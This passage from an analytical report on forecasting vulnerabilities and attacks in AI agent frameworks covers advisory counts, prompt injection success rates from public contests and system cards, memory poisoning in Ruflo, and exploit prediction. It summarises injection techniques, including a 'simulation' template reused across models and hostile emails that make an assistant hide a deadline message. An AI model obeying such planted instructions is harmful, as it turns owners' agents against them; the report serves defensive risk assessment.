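Even this interval may be too narrow, because the calculation draws a new rate every day, so busy and quiet days partly cancel out over the 46 days. In OpenClaw's record, busy and quiet spells lasted for weeks. A more cautious forecaster could draw one rate for the whole period and estimate r from the two February waves, which averaged 4.3 and 12.5 advisories a day. That gives an r of about 2 and an interval of roughly 40 to 990 advisories, or about 1 to 21 a day. Two waves are too few to estimate r reliably, but the result indicates how much of the forecast's remaining precision depends on assuming that bursts are short.

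### Borrowing a rate from other frameworks

A framework that is a few days old may have no advisories at all, and a constant rate estimated from zero reports is zero. A prior rate avoids this by starting from the experience of comparable products. The forecaster treats that experience as a imaginary advisories over b imaginary days. After n real advisories in t real days, the estimated rate is

(a + n)/(b + t)

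If b is large, the comparison products dominate. As t grows, the framework's own record takes over.

Comparable products are hard to find. Segal and colleagues linked 31,343 reviewed GitHub advisories to 7,739 repositories, an average of about four each. Most have only one, while OpenClaw has 629 and the machine-learning library TensorFlow has 421. The average also leaves out every project with no advisories. Older records would mislead too, because GitHub reviewed about four times as many advisories per day in 2026 as in the previous three years, and Segal and colleagues found that the growth was spread across many projects.

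For agent software, Costa's counts for the first half of 2026 provide a small example: 120 advisories for PraisonAI and 6 for LangChain in 181 days, or 0.66 and 0.033 a day. A forecaster could simply pool them, which makes a = 126 and b = 362. For OpenClaw on February 28, the estimated rate would then be

(126 + 223)/(362 + 29) = 0.89 a day

That predicts 41 advisories over the next 46 days, with a Poisson interval from 28 to 54. The actual number was 247. Costa's counts run to the end of June, so nobody could have made this calculation in February. Pooling narrows the interval because it assumes that all three frameworks share one rate, which is false.

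A better method estimates how much rates vary between frameworks. A gamma distribution that matches the mean and spread of the PraisonAI and LangChain rates has a = 0.6 and b = 1.75. Because the two rates differ twentyfold, the frameworks' combined year of history counts for less than two days of a new framework's own record. OpenClaw's forecast falls only from 354 to 334.

This weaker prior does help when there is almost no data. For a framework with no advisories in its first two weeks, it gives an expected 1.2 advisories over the next 30 days and about a 96 percent chance of five or fewer. This is more sensible than forecasting zero, but it assumes the framework's rate stays constant. On January 30, OpenClaw had gone about 77 days without an advisory. The same calculation would have predicted 0.2 advisories in the next 29 days, but there were 223.

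A forecaster could combine the two repairs, using a prior for the average rate and a gamma-Poisson model for the clusters. Neither would have predicted the sudden publicity at the end of January. To account for that possibility, the forecaster would need to estimate the probability that the framework becomes famous and make a separate forecast for that case.

### Predicting the kind of flaw

Suwansathit and colleagues classify the flaws in OpenClaw's advisories, and Zhang and colleagues try to detect such flaws automatically. Neither group aims to forecast how many advisories will follow. TrendAI's projections for 2026 cover whole categories of AI software, not individual frameworks.

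Zhang and colleagues ran an out-of-sample test of what later flaws look like. They used the 229 advisories from before April 1 to write rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two tools that search source code for risky patterns. They then ran the rules once on the 217 later advisories, which they had not examined when writing the rules.

| Tool | Standard rules, later advisories | With added rules, earlier advisories | With added rules, later advisories |
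|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 79.0% | 75.1% |

The added rules caught almost as large a share of the later flaws as of the flaws they were based on, so the later flaws probably resembled the earlier ones. However, the scoring was generous, because a rule got credit for any alert in a file that the developers changed to fix the flaw, even if the alert concerned something else. When the researchers ran the rules on OpenClaw's code from June 5, only 6 of the 50 alerts they checked by hand were genuine.

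A maintainer could still use such rules to decide where to look next, because the same kinds of mistake recurred while the rate of advisories rose and fell. Those six genuine alerts also came from code dated seven weeks after the April 15 advisory total. Under the logistic model, that total implied that only one advisory remained.

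## Attacks that work on the model's behavior

Prompt injection can succeed even when a framework's code works as its developers intended. Advisories rarely cover such attacks (only 11 of OpenClaw's 470 concerned the text the model reads), so a forecast needs another source of data.

Researchers measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants. To forecast incidents from that rate, one also has to know how often attackers try, whether their attempts succeed and fail together, and which model each agent uses.

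### No line to fix

When OpenClaw's developers stopped the Telegram connection from trusting usernames, the attack that exploited this trust failed for everyone who installed the update. A model's tendency to obey hidden instructions is harder to fix because it comes from the model's training, which a framework's maintainers usually don't control, rather than from a line of code. The company that trains the model can make an attack less likely to succeed, but can rarely make it impossible. Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same hostile text can fail once and succeed the next time.

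The same framework also behaves differently with another model. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five related products. The table totals the cases in which the attack succeeded for OpenClaw with two different models and for KimiClaw, a cloud service that Moonshot AI built on OpenClaw.

| Attacker's aim | Cases | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 |
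|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveying the computer and network | 43 | 26 | 26 | 34 |
| Stealing credentials | 14 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Obtaining attack tools | 14 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Spreading to other computers | 12 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Sending data out | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 107 | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| Total | 205 | 40 | 50 | 84 |

Changing the model raised OpenClaw's total from 40 to 50, which could easily be chance. Changing only the framework raised the total from 50 to 84, which is very unlikely to be chance. KimiClaw still did better than OpenClaw at preventing data leaks, perhaps partly because its website blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms. The ranking of the three combinations therefore depends on the kind of harm.

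Many of the cases are direct commands that an owner might legitimately give, such as a request to list network addresses. The test therefore mostly measures what an agent will do for someone who can already give it orders, and is less informative about how often a hidden sentence on a web page takes control of the agent.

Other models can differ much more than these two. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with six models. The agent resisted 17 percent of them with the weakest model and 83 percent with the strongest. People who run OpenClaw choose their own models, so the framework has no single attack success rate to forecast from.

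### Two public competitions

The largest tests of these attacks are contests in which members of the public try to subvert agents for prizes. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the results. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools, a set of rules and a forbidden outcome, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Nearly 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they faced. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts heard appeals.

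Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4 percent. Every model eventually failed in every scenario. Zou and colleagues report a higher average success rate of 12.7 percent, probably because they divide by user sessions, which can contain several attempts. By that measure, instructions hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1 percent of the time and direct requests 5.7 percent.

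Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 effective attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios. With ten, most models failed in nearly every scenario. Two of those models had not been in the contest, so attackers had no chance to practice on them.

A second contest tested only indirect injection and also required the agent's final reply to hide what had happened. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the whole conversation before adding their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Real attackers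 seldom have either advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating these rates as the frequency of attacks in the field.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026 with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, says that a three-week contest with large prizes now targets agent products that people use. Results from such a contest would be more useful to a forecaster because it tests the model, the framework and its safeguards together.

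### Whether the attacks run out

In discovery models with a ceiling, discoveries slow as flaws run out. In the second contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every AI model, with no sign of slowing.

The contest would have produced much the same line if only a few tricks worked, so the line is not good evidence of an endless supply of attacks. Developers did not fix what participants found during the contest, and Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could change a few words of a successful attack and score again. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation, appeared in 63 nearly identical versions and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

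The number of flaws depends on what counts as one. Dziemian and colleagues had a language model label the techniques in each contest submission, grouped the labels into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced those to 27 strategies. The contest produced 8,648 flaws if each successful text counts as one, or 27 if each strategy does.

An attack can be worded in a practically unlimited number of ways, but new techniques may become harder to find. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but by the researchers' own measure, most of the variety in both collections appeared early.

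The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks with attacks neither had seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other copy on 11. This gap could be due to chance, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few techniques, so training on it left the model vulnerable to others. A developer who announces that it has fixed 7,000 attacks may therefore have removed very little of the risk.

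A stronger automated attacker can find more weaknesses in a model that seems to have few left. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes tests of the model, reports results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, 2.68 percent of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93 percent of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in the same scenarios. Gray Swan had trained both versions on the test scenarios, an advantage real attackers lack, but the low first figure clearly reflected the attacker's limits as well as the model's strength.

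Some parts of the discovery models still apply. Search effort matters, people probably find the easy techniques first, and training can make a known technique much less effective against a particular model. A forecaster could fit a curve to the number of distinct techniques, given a consistent way to classify them. But successful attacks could keep increasing after that curve levelled off, because one technique can be worded in any number of ways. A fix may not last either, since the next model can be vulnerable to a technique that the last one resisted.

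### One attempt and many

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Even a low success rate per email is a serious risk for an agent that reads hundreds of hostile emails. With p = 0.5 percent, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the second contest, and n = 200, the probability of at least one successful attack is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

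Published tests at one attempt and at many attempts can be used to check the formula. The first two rows of the table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat, and the other rows come from Anthropic's system cards of July and September 2026. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

| Model | One attempt | Many attempts | If attempts were independent |
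|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% at 15 | 1.5% |

The formula gives too high a figure in every row, although rounding could explain the last one. The main reason is that an average success rate hides large differences between situations. In one of Anthropic's July tests, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Of those 2,800 attempts, 15 succeeded, or about 0.54 percent. If that rate had applied to every scenario, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them. Instead, all 15 successes came from one scenario.

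The figures for Opus 4.5 fit a simple version of this explanation. If each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success in 63 percent of situations and no chance in the rest, the expected success rates are 4.7 percent at one attempt, 34 percent at ten and 63 percent at 100. The Decoder reports 4.7, 33.6 and 63 percent. Other mixtures could also fit, but a single success probability for all situations can't.

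The same forecast of average successful attacks can mean very different risks for an owner deciding whether to use the framework, depending on how vulnerability varies between agents. If each owner runs one agent that receives 200 hostile messages, and every agent has a 0.5 percent chance of obeying each message, 63 percent of owners suffer at least one successful attack. If instead a tenth of agents have a 5 percent chance and the others have none, only 10 percent of owners do. The average is one success per owner in both cases, but in the second case the affected tenth suffer about ten each. An insurer who pays for each success would expect the same total cost in both cases.

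When a developer publishes only an average, readers can't tell how much repeated attempts help an attacker. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for a newer model, which implies a failure rate of 2.87 percent. If the failures were independent, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 35 percent of the time. If the same 2.87 percent of situations always failed and the others never did, the attacker's success rate would stay at 2.87 percent.

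### From a success rate to an incident rate

A rough forecast of incidents multiplies four numbers:

incidents per month = N × h × p × d

The forecast number of incidents a month is N × h × p × d, where N is the number of agents running the framework, h is the number of hostile texts each agent reads in a month, p is the chance that a text takes effect, and d is the share of agents with enough access for the attack to do harm. If 10,000 agents each read two hostile texts a month, p is 0.5 percent and d is one half, the forecast is 50 incidents a month.

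Controlled tests estimate only p. For a new framework, N is uncertain for the same reasons that limit internet scans, and h is even harder to estimate. When an agent ignores a hidden instruction, its owner usually has nothing to report, so most failed attempts go uncounted. h also depends on the work the agent does. If h could be anywhere from 0.02 to 20, the forecast ranges from 0.5 to 500 incidents a month, and a more precise estimate of p would barely narrow that range.

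The value of p measured in the laboratory may also be too high or too low for real deployments. Anthropic argues that its tests favor the attacker, because real attackers don't know the target's setup and risk being detected if they keep trying. That would make the real p lower.

However, a contest's success rate includes all the failed drafts, while a real attacker can rent the same model, practice in private and send only the text that works. Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, and at least half worked again. For Opus 4.5, that is roughly a hundred times the 0.5 percent success rate for all attempts. The repeated attacks used the same scenario, so a rehearsed attack would probably succeed less often against a stranger's agent, but its success rate could still exceed 0.5 percent.

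Attacks that succeed on one model can also work on others. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL almost never worked on the strongest Claude models. An attacker who breaks a strong model can therefore attack many weaker ones with little extra work.

For the same reason, incidents are likely to come in groups. Suppose someone sends one hostile email to 1,000 agents that use the same model, and the average chance of success is 0.5 percent. If the outcomes are independent, the email will compromise about five agents, and usually between one and ten. If the agents all react alike, it has a 1 in 200 chance of compromising all 1,000 and otherwise compromises none. The average is five in both cases. Differences in the agents' tasks and randomness in the model's output put real attacks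 somewhere between these extremes, so a Poisson interval around an average of five would be much too narrow.

### When the model changes

A new model can suddenly change a framework's incident rate. The table gives attack success rates from Anthropic's July tests of models without extra safeguards. Each model used extended thinking, in which it writes out its reasoning before acting.

| Model | Coding, share of attempts | Web browsing, share of attempts |
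|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 29.7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 3.70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.93% |

Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 would have cut the attack success rate in web browsing by a factor of more than eight, while moving from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5, perhaps for its greater ability, would have quadrupled it. Mythos 5 was about as resistant as Opus 5 in coding, but attacks on it succeeded eight times as often in a browser, so whether switching models raises or lowers the risk can depend on what the agent does.

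A single setting can change how often attacks succeed. With thinking turned off, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 rose from 7 to 17 percent in coding but fell from 32 to 18 percent in browsing.

The provider can also switch models in the middle of a task. Anthropic redirects some requests flagged by its safety filters to an older model. In the September coding test with the original version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the valid requests addressed to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77 percent of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate of 9.26 percent therefore came almost entirely from Opus 4.8, and a framework's maintainers could not have predicted it from the name of the model they chose.

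The measured rate can change even if the model doesn't. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 percent chance of success against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September the figure was 4.8 percent, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Errors matter too. Gray Swan discovered that some tests labeled "without thinking" had in fact allowed the models to think. In the corrected test of Opus 5 operating a screen, the success rate was 3.57 percent, where the earlier card had listed 0.39. (The later test also allowed requests to fall back to an older model, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.)

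Relative rates are more useful to a forecaster than absolute ones because the unknown amount of hostile text cancels out. If agents that browse the web with Opus 4.8 suffer 20 successful attacks a month, the July figures suggest about 2.3 a month after a switch to Opus 5, as long as attackers keep sending the same texts.

Attack test results may not hold for long. In coding tests in September, the original Shade's attacks succeeded less than a third as often against Opus 5 as against Fable 5.1. The stronger Shade's attacks succeeded 91 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 57 percent against Fable 5.1, so the model that had been more resistant became the less resistant one. A forecaster should start a new series whenever the model changes, test the new model with current attacks, and widen the forecast interval as those attacks age.

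### Poisoned memory

A forecaster can usually assume that an owner who installs the fix for an ordinary flaw is safe from it. An agent's memory weakens this assumption, because text that an attacker has stored there can keep influencing the model after the fix.

Ruflo, an open-source program that coordinates groups of coding agents, had a flaw of this kind. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail*, Ruflo's default installation left a connection to its tools open without a password. Anyone who could reach it over the network could run commands, read the owner's keys for AI services, and alter the stored patterns from which the agents learn. The Spanish cybersecurity institute's database entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

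The security company Noma disclosed the flaw on June 30, 2026, and Ruflo's developers released a fix within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026). The fix closed the open connection but could not identify memories an attacker had already planted. The article therefore also advises owners to replace their keys, check the agents' memory for tampering and rebuild the installation from a clean copy.

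The flaw was conventional, and discovery models would count it as one report, but its consequences are harder to model. Suppose attackers had poisoned 50 installations before the fix, every owner updated the next day, and a tenth of the remaining owners cleaned their agents' memory each week. After ten weeks, about 17 updated agents would still be acting on planted instructions. Forecasting incidents would therefore require estimating how quickly owners clean their agents' memory as well as how quickly they update. It would also require a rule for whether a poisoned agent that misbehaves five times counts as one incident or five.

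### Limiting what the agent can do

Some security researchers think forecasters should worry less about p. If an agent can't send messages, no hidden instruction can make it mail out a password, however easily the model is fooled. Such limits reduce d in the formula for incidents. Because d depends on settings that people can inspect, forecasters might be able to predict harm even if they can't predict the model's behavior.

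Microsoft's FIDES applies this idea, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It uses information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what untrusted data can influence. This is meant to block indirect prompt injection with a fixed rule instead of relying on the model to recognize it. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that limit agents' abilities and keep untrusted text from influencing which actions they choose.

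The best numerical evidence comes from Anthropic's July browser tests. The company's "auto mode" uses filters to check incoming text for injected instructions and another filter to block dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attack success rates ranged from 0.93 percent for Sonnet 5 to 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8. With them, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 or Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, and only 0.08 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. The safeguards reduced a more than 30-fold difference between models to less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would make forecasting easier.

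Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent in similar scenarios. The attackers also may not have had a fair chance to adapt. For the September version of the test, Anthropic generated the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the July result alongside OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both could be true, since a product can stop every attack in a fixed set and still be vulnerable to new ones.

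Filters of this kind can misclassify text too, so they cannot be relied on to stop every attack. The filters on incoming text reduced the stronger Shade's success rate against Opus 5 from 91 to 18 percent, but Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. That test did not include the filter on actions.

Shan and colleagues tested a layer that checked OpenClaw's tool requests against 35 rules, ran a second check on their intent, and asked a person to approve risky ones. It helped modestly, stopping up to eight attacks that OpenClaw alone had let through. Depending on the model, OpenClaw resisted 17 to 83 percent of attacks without the layer and 19 to 92 percent with it. The choice of model still affected resistance far more than the added layer did.

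Strict limits work better but make an agent less useful, and some harm requires only ordinary permissions. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a hostile email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An assistant that sorts email needs to be able to mark messages as read and choose what to leave out. Limits can prevent such an agent from stealing files, but they can't easily block harmful uses of its normal abilities without also blocking helpful ones.

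The limits are also software and have their own flaws. OpenClaw's command policy alone accounted for 77 advisories. Moving the defense from the model to the framework therefore means that the vulnerability models again cover part of the problem, and these at least concern flaws that developers can count and fix.

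## From reported flaws to attacks and incidents

Forecasting attacks from a forecast of reported flaws requires a conversion rate, the share of those flaws that attackers go on to use. Researchers have tried to estimate that share for operating systems and browsers. Agent frameworks have a much shorter record. OpenClaw has hundreds of published flaws, but at least one other framework has more confirmed attacks.

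### Predicting exploits from all reported flaws

In *Predicting the Discovery Pattern of Publically Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, Movahedi, Cukier and Gashi (2020) tried to forecast only the exploited flaws in the eight products they had used earlier to compare curves with a neural network. They counted a flaw as exploited if the Exploit Database, a public archive used by security testers, held attack code for it. The study therefore forecasts public exploits rather than attacks, since testers can publish code that no criminal uses and criminals can keep their own code private.

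Exploited flaws are scarce. Windows had 748 among 3,100 reported flaws, and Cisco's IOS had only 27 among 650. The researchers therefore compared fitting eight discovery models directly to the exploited flaws with fitting the same models to all flaws and scaling the result down. To scale it, they divided by the typical ratio of the time between exploited flaws to the time between flaws of any kind. If a product gets a new flaw every 10 days and a new exploited one every 50 days, the ratio is 5, and a forecast of 100 flaws becomes a forecast of 20 exploited ones. The researchers also trained a neural network to estimate the number of exploited flaws from the totals for all flaws.

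The models used data up to the end of 2014 to predict the running total of exploited flaws from 2015 to 2017. The table gives the average error for the best curve that passed a goodness-of-fit test.

| Product | Curve fitted to exploited flaws | Curve fitted to all flaws, then scaled | Network using all flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 8.4% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Mac | 26.1% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Cisco IOS | 2.8% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
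| Linux | 4.0% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Internet Explorer | 6.5% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Safari | 12.6% | 28.8% | 8.7% |
| Firefox | 1.0% | 16.7% | 2.6% |
| Chrome | 27.1% | 53.1% | 17.8% |

Movahedi and colleagues conclude that using all flaws gives better forecasts for seven of the eight products. But in all seven cases the better forecast came from the network, which they could not train on exploited flaws alone because there were too few. Among the curves, scaling down from all flaws gave better forecasts only for Mac and Internet Explorer, so the advantage may come from the network rather than the extra data. As in the earlier study, the network may have had recent totals that the curves lacked. Errors also look small when they are measured on running totals, as with Cisco IOS, where 1.7 percent of 27 flaws is less than half a flaw.

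The scaling factors varied widely. In both Cisco IOS and Chrome, about one flaw in 24 had a public exploit, so the ratio of waiting times would have been about 24 for each if reports of flaws and exploits had arrived steadily. It was 5.7 for Cisco IOS and 50 for Chrome. A new framework has no ratio of its own, and borrowing one of these instead of the other would change the forecast almost ninefold.

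### What counts as exploited

A known-exploited list includes only flaws with evidence of real attacks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the best-known one, and federal civilian agencies must fix each flaw on it by a set date. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), CISA's list holds 1,513 flaws, while VulnCheck's, which draws on CISA's and other sources, holds 4,599. Networks of attack sensors record attacks on far more flaws. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month.

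Counts of exploited flaws can differ by a factor of eight between sources, partly because sensors record all attempts, even those against machines that don't have the flaw. Forecasters therefore have to specify which list or sensor network they will use to count "exploited flaws".

### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which a working group at FIRST oversees, is the most developed tool for estimating which flaws attackers will use. Every day it gives each published CVE a probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit that flaw in the next 30 days.

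Version 3, described in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), uses 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as whether exploit code is public, whether common hacking tools look for the flaw, how often people mention it on Twitter, who makes the product and how old the flaw is. The data on which flaws were attacked comes from intrusion sensors and honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers. The model is a sequence of decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors of the earlier ones.

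Jacobs and colleagues judge EPSS scores by efficiency, the share of selected flaws that attackers then target, and coverage, the share of all targeted flaws that the selection includes. In December 2022, a company that fixed every flaw with an EPSS score of at least 0.36 would have fixed 3.5 percent of all CVEs, with an efficiency of 78.5 percent and coverage of 67.8 percent. Fixing every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more would have covered 82 percent of the targeted flaws but required fixing 58 percent of all CVEs. Selecting flaws by EPSS score could match that coverage by fixing 7.3 percent of CVEs.

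EPSS version 5 came out on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 on data from May 4, compared with 0.514 for version 4. The score measures how well the model ranks attacked flaws above the rest, not the share of its predictions that were right. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. Empirical Security helps build the model and sells support for it.

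A forecaster also needs the probabilities to be calibrated. Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0162 for EPSS version 3. This is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if an attack occurred and 0 if not. The score is low partly because attacks are rare. Giving every CVE the same 4 percent probability, roughly the true average that month, would have scored about 0.040, so the error for EPSS was about 60 percent lower.

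If the scores are calibrated probabilities, their sum is the expected number of exploited flaws. For a framework with 50 CVEs that each score 0.5 percent, the expected number over the next 30 days is 0.25. The chance that at least one is exploited is 22 percent if the flaws are independent. Summing the scores is better than multiplying the number of CVEs by a fixed ratio because it accounts for how likely each flaw is to be exploited.

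Outside researchers have found weaker results when they used CISA's list as the outcome. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) selected the top 5 percent of CVEs by EPSS version 4 score 30 days after publication, then checked which flaws CISA added to its list in the following 180 days. For CVEs published from mid-March to December 2025, the selection contained 16 of the 40 flaws that CISA added, compared with 5 for a selection by severity. For the first quarter of 2026, it contained 3 of 11, compared with 4 for the selection by severity. A random 5 percent would have contained about two of the 40 and probably none or one of the 11. The second sample is too small to rank the methods, and the test scores EPSS on an outcome it wasn't designed to predict.

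A forecaster who waits a month for better information is too late to predict most of the flaws that reach CISA's list. In the same data, CISA listed 132 of the 2025 flaws within 210 days, 92 of them by day 30. For early 2026, it had listed 33 of 44 by day 30.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, examined monthly EPSS scores through 2024 for 1,226 flaws on CISA's list. Only 19.9 percent ever scored 0.5 or more before CISA listed them, and 22.4 percent had no score. Koscinski and colleagues suggest that EPSS may be unreliable for predicting exploitation, but the low scores are weak evidence for that. If 1,000 flaws each have a 4 percent chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 40 of them, and a well-calibrated forecaster will have given none a score near 0.5. The missing scores are a more serious problem, because no model of this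 kind can score a flaw before it has a CVE number.

That requirement also excludes many flaws in new agent frameworks, since only about a third of OpenClaw's advisories had a CVE number in March. Version 3 of EPSS had no separate label for suppliers with fewer than 10 CVEs, so it would have grouped a new framework's maker with other obscure suppliers. The sensors behind version 3 mostly recognized known attack patterns in network traffic to public-facing machines. A hostile chat message that gets an agent to send out a password would rarely match these patterns. EPSS scores only flaws that are already public, so a forecast for a framework's first year would still need an estimate of how many more will become public.

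### Attacks on Langflow, PraisonAI and Flowise

Langflow, the program for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen, has one of the clearest records of attacks. CISA added one Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to its list of exploited flaws in May 2025. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, describes another, in the part of the server that builds public workflows. The server accepted Python code without a login and ran it outside any sandbox. According to Particle's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow RCE to KEV, Sets April 8 Deadline*, researchers saw attacks within about 20 hours of the advisory, although nobody had published exploit code. The attackers then stole files that held access keys.

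More attacks followed. ThaiCERT, Thailand's cybersecurity response team, reported two further additions to CISA's list in *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) and *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). In *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026), Arghire reported attacks on another flaw that also let outsiders run Python code without logging in.

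| Langflow flaw | Date of report in 2026 | What the report established |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | March 26 | CISA had listed it |
| CVE-2026-55255 | July 9 | CISA had listed it |
| CVE-2026-9198 | August 6 | CISA had listed it |
| CVE-2026-0768 | September 1 | Attackers were using it |

Langflow users who updated to version 1.9.0 to fix the March flaw were still vulnerable to the one CISA listed in August, which affected every version from 1.0.0 through 1.10.0. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* rates the August flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and warns that an attacker without an account could take over a default installation.

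PraisonAI's flaw took even less effort to exploit. An older server program in the package came with its login check switched off, so anyone who could reach it could list the owner's agents or start their workflow. In *CVE-2026-44338*, Michael Clark (2026) reports that GitHub published the advisory at 13:56 UTC on May 11, 2026. A scanner using the name CVE-Detector/1.0 requested the vulnerable address at 17:40, three hours and 44 minutes later. Clark works for Sysdig, a security company that runs internet-connected systems to measure such delays.

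The scanner confirmed that it could get in but didn't start the workflow, so this was a probe, not a completed attack. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) nevertheless includes an entry from another known-exploited list, Previdian's, that marks exploitation as confirmed. The same record contains a CISA assessment dated May 8, three days before the advisory that Clark describes, so the flaw may already have been public and the real delay may have been days instead of hours.

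Attackers are sometimes slower. They targeted Flowise, another program for building agents, months after its developers had released a patch. Attackers can still exploit old flaws because owners update slowly. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed only 15.5 percent of its open vulnerabilities in a month. A forecast that stops counting a flaw's victims when the patch appears will miss attacks like the one on Flowise.

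### Why flaw counts and attacks diverge

In early June 2026, Radical Notion counted 401 CVEs for OpenClaw's main package. Eleven had a public exploit, and none was on CISA's list. Langflow had at least two flaws on the list by then and at least four by early August.

It is not very surprising that CISA has listed none of OpenClaw's 401 CVEs. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 data, CISA listed 132 of about 38,460 valid CVEs within 210 days, or 0.34 percent. At that rate, 401 CVEs would produce an average of 1.4 listings, and there would be none about 25 percent of the time. Many of OpenClaw's CVEs were also only a few months old, so CISA had had less time to list them. Langflow's four listings are unusual, because a product would need nearly 1,200 CVEs to expect that many at the same rate.

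Exposure to the internet probably explains part of the difference. Anyone who could reach a Langflow server could exploit the flaw from March. Exploiting OpenClaw's flaw in Nextcloud Talk required an account on the same chat server, and the project recommends keeping the agent off the public internet. But scans found tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations on the public internet anyway, so a lack of exposed targets can't fully explain the difference.

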